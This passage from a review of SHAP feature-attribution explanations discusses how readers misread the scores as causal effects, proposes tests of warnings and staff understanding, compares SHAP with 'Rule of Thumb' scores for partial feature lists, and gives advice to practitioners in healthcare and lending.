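It is hard to say how many readers would make this mistake. In *EUCA*, some participants assumed that feature attribution was causal, and participants tended to act on the highest-scoring features, but the study doesn't report how often. Sarpong and Commey quote three misreadings from published papers but don't count how common they are. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its SHAP score. That is wrong even for the earlier linear credit model, where ten years in a job scored 18 points but another year would add only 3. The review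 of business papers counted causal and other claims about the data, but it covered researchers' conclusions rather than ordinary readers' beliefs.

None of these studies measured how many people read a SHAP score as the effect of changing the feature, or whether a warning makes them less likely to do so. A simple experiment could show participants a SHAP chart and ask whether the prediction would rise or fall if one feature increased. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see a warning. A separate question would ask about the real-world outcome, because people who answer correctly about the model may still be wrong about the disease.

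A short warning may not be enough. The data scientists in the 2020 study had a tutorial, but few of the people surveyed could describe the charts accurately. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people judged how much each word in a text had influenced a model, and word length affected their answers even though the explanation explicitly showed each word's influence. Neither study tested a warning about causes, so a well-placed one might still work.

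Practitioners also get inconsistent advice. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tell clinical researchers that SHAP scores describe associations and that a high score may reflect an unmeasured factor. But their instructions for reading a SHAP chart say that negative values "lower disease risk". Their example is a patient whose risk is 15 per cent when the average is 10, with +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. A clinician could easily conclude that the drugs had cut the patient's risk by one percentage point. It would be safer to write "Her medications lower the model's estimate by one point, compared with the average patient", though nobody in these studies tested whether readers would understand that better.

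### What readers can infer from part of a list

Readers often see only the highest scores, such as the four features in the Feedzai charts. SHAP scores add up to the model's prediction only when every feature is included. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores for people who know only some of the features. The method fits one additive model to an AI system's outputs while randomly hiding features, so that adding the scores of the known features to a constant gives a reasonable estimate of the output.

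In the two-card example, this method with a squared-error fit gives each 1 a score of 0.25 and uses 0.25 as the constant. If only one card is face up, the estimate is 0.5, which is correct, while SHAP gives 0.625. If both cards are face up, SHAP gives the correct output of 1, but the new method gives 0.75.

SHAP and Rule of Thumb scores can have opposite signs. For a 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, age lowers the predicted probability according to Rule of Thumb but raises it according to SHAP. The charts look alike, so a reader who didn't know which method produced them could draw the wrong conclusion.

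Rawal and colleagues also compared the scores with human annotations of court judgments. Their method scored 0.77 at picking out the passages people had marked as important, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP also did well, scoring 0.74. This comparison measures agreement about which passages matter, but it doesn't test whether someone who sees a few scores can predict the system's decision.

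### Advice for practitioners

*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends training an additive model on the same data before relying on SHAP. If the additive model is as accurate as the opaque one, or reproduces its predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If not, interactions probably matter, and the scores may hide them. Reproducing the predictions is the better test, because two models can be equally accurate and use different features. If the additive model passes, the team should consider using it instead of the opaque one.

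Padmanabhan and colleagues sensibly point researchers to other charts for questions about how a prediction changes with a feature. An individual conditional expectation plot, for example, shows how one patient's predicted risk changes as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The plot still describes the model, not the patient's body, so Carriero and colleagues' warning about treatment advice applies to it too.

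These checks don't show whether the intended readers understand the result. A hospital or lender can test this by giving staff a few real cases with their SHAP charts, asking what the model would predict if one feature changed, and comparing their answers with the model's actual output. The test should include some cases the model got wrong and a group of staff who don't see the charts, to show whether the scores help staff catch the model's mistakes or only make them more confident.
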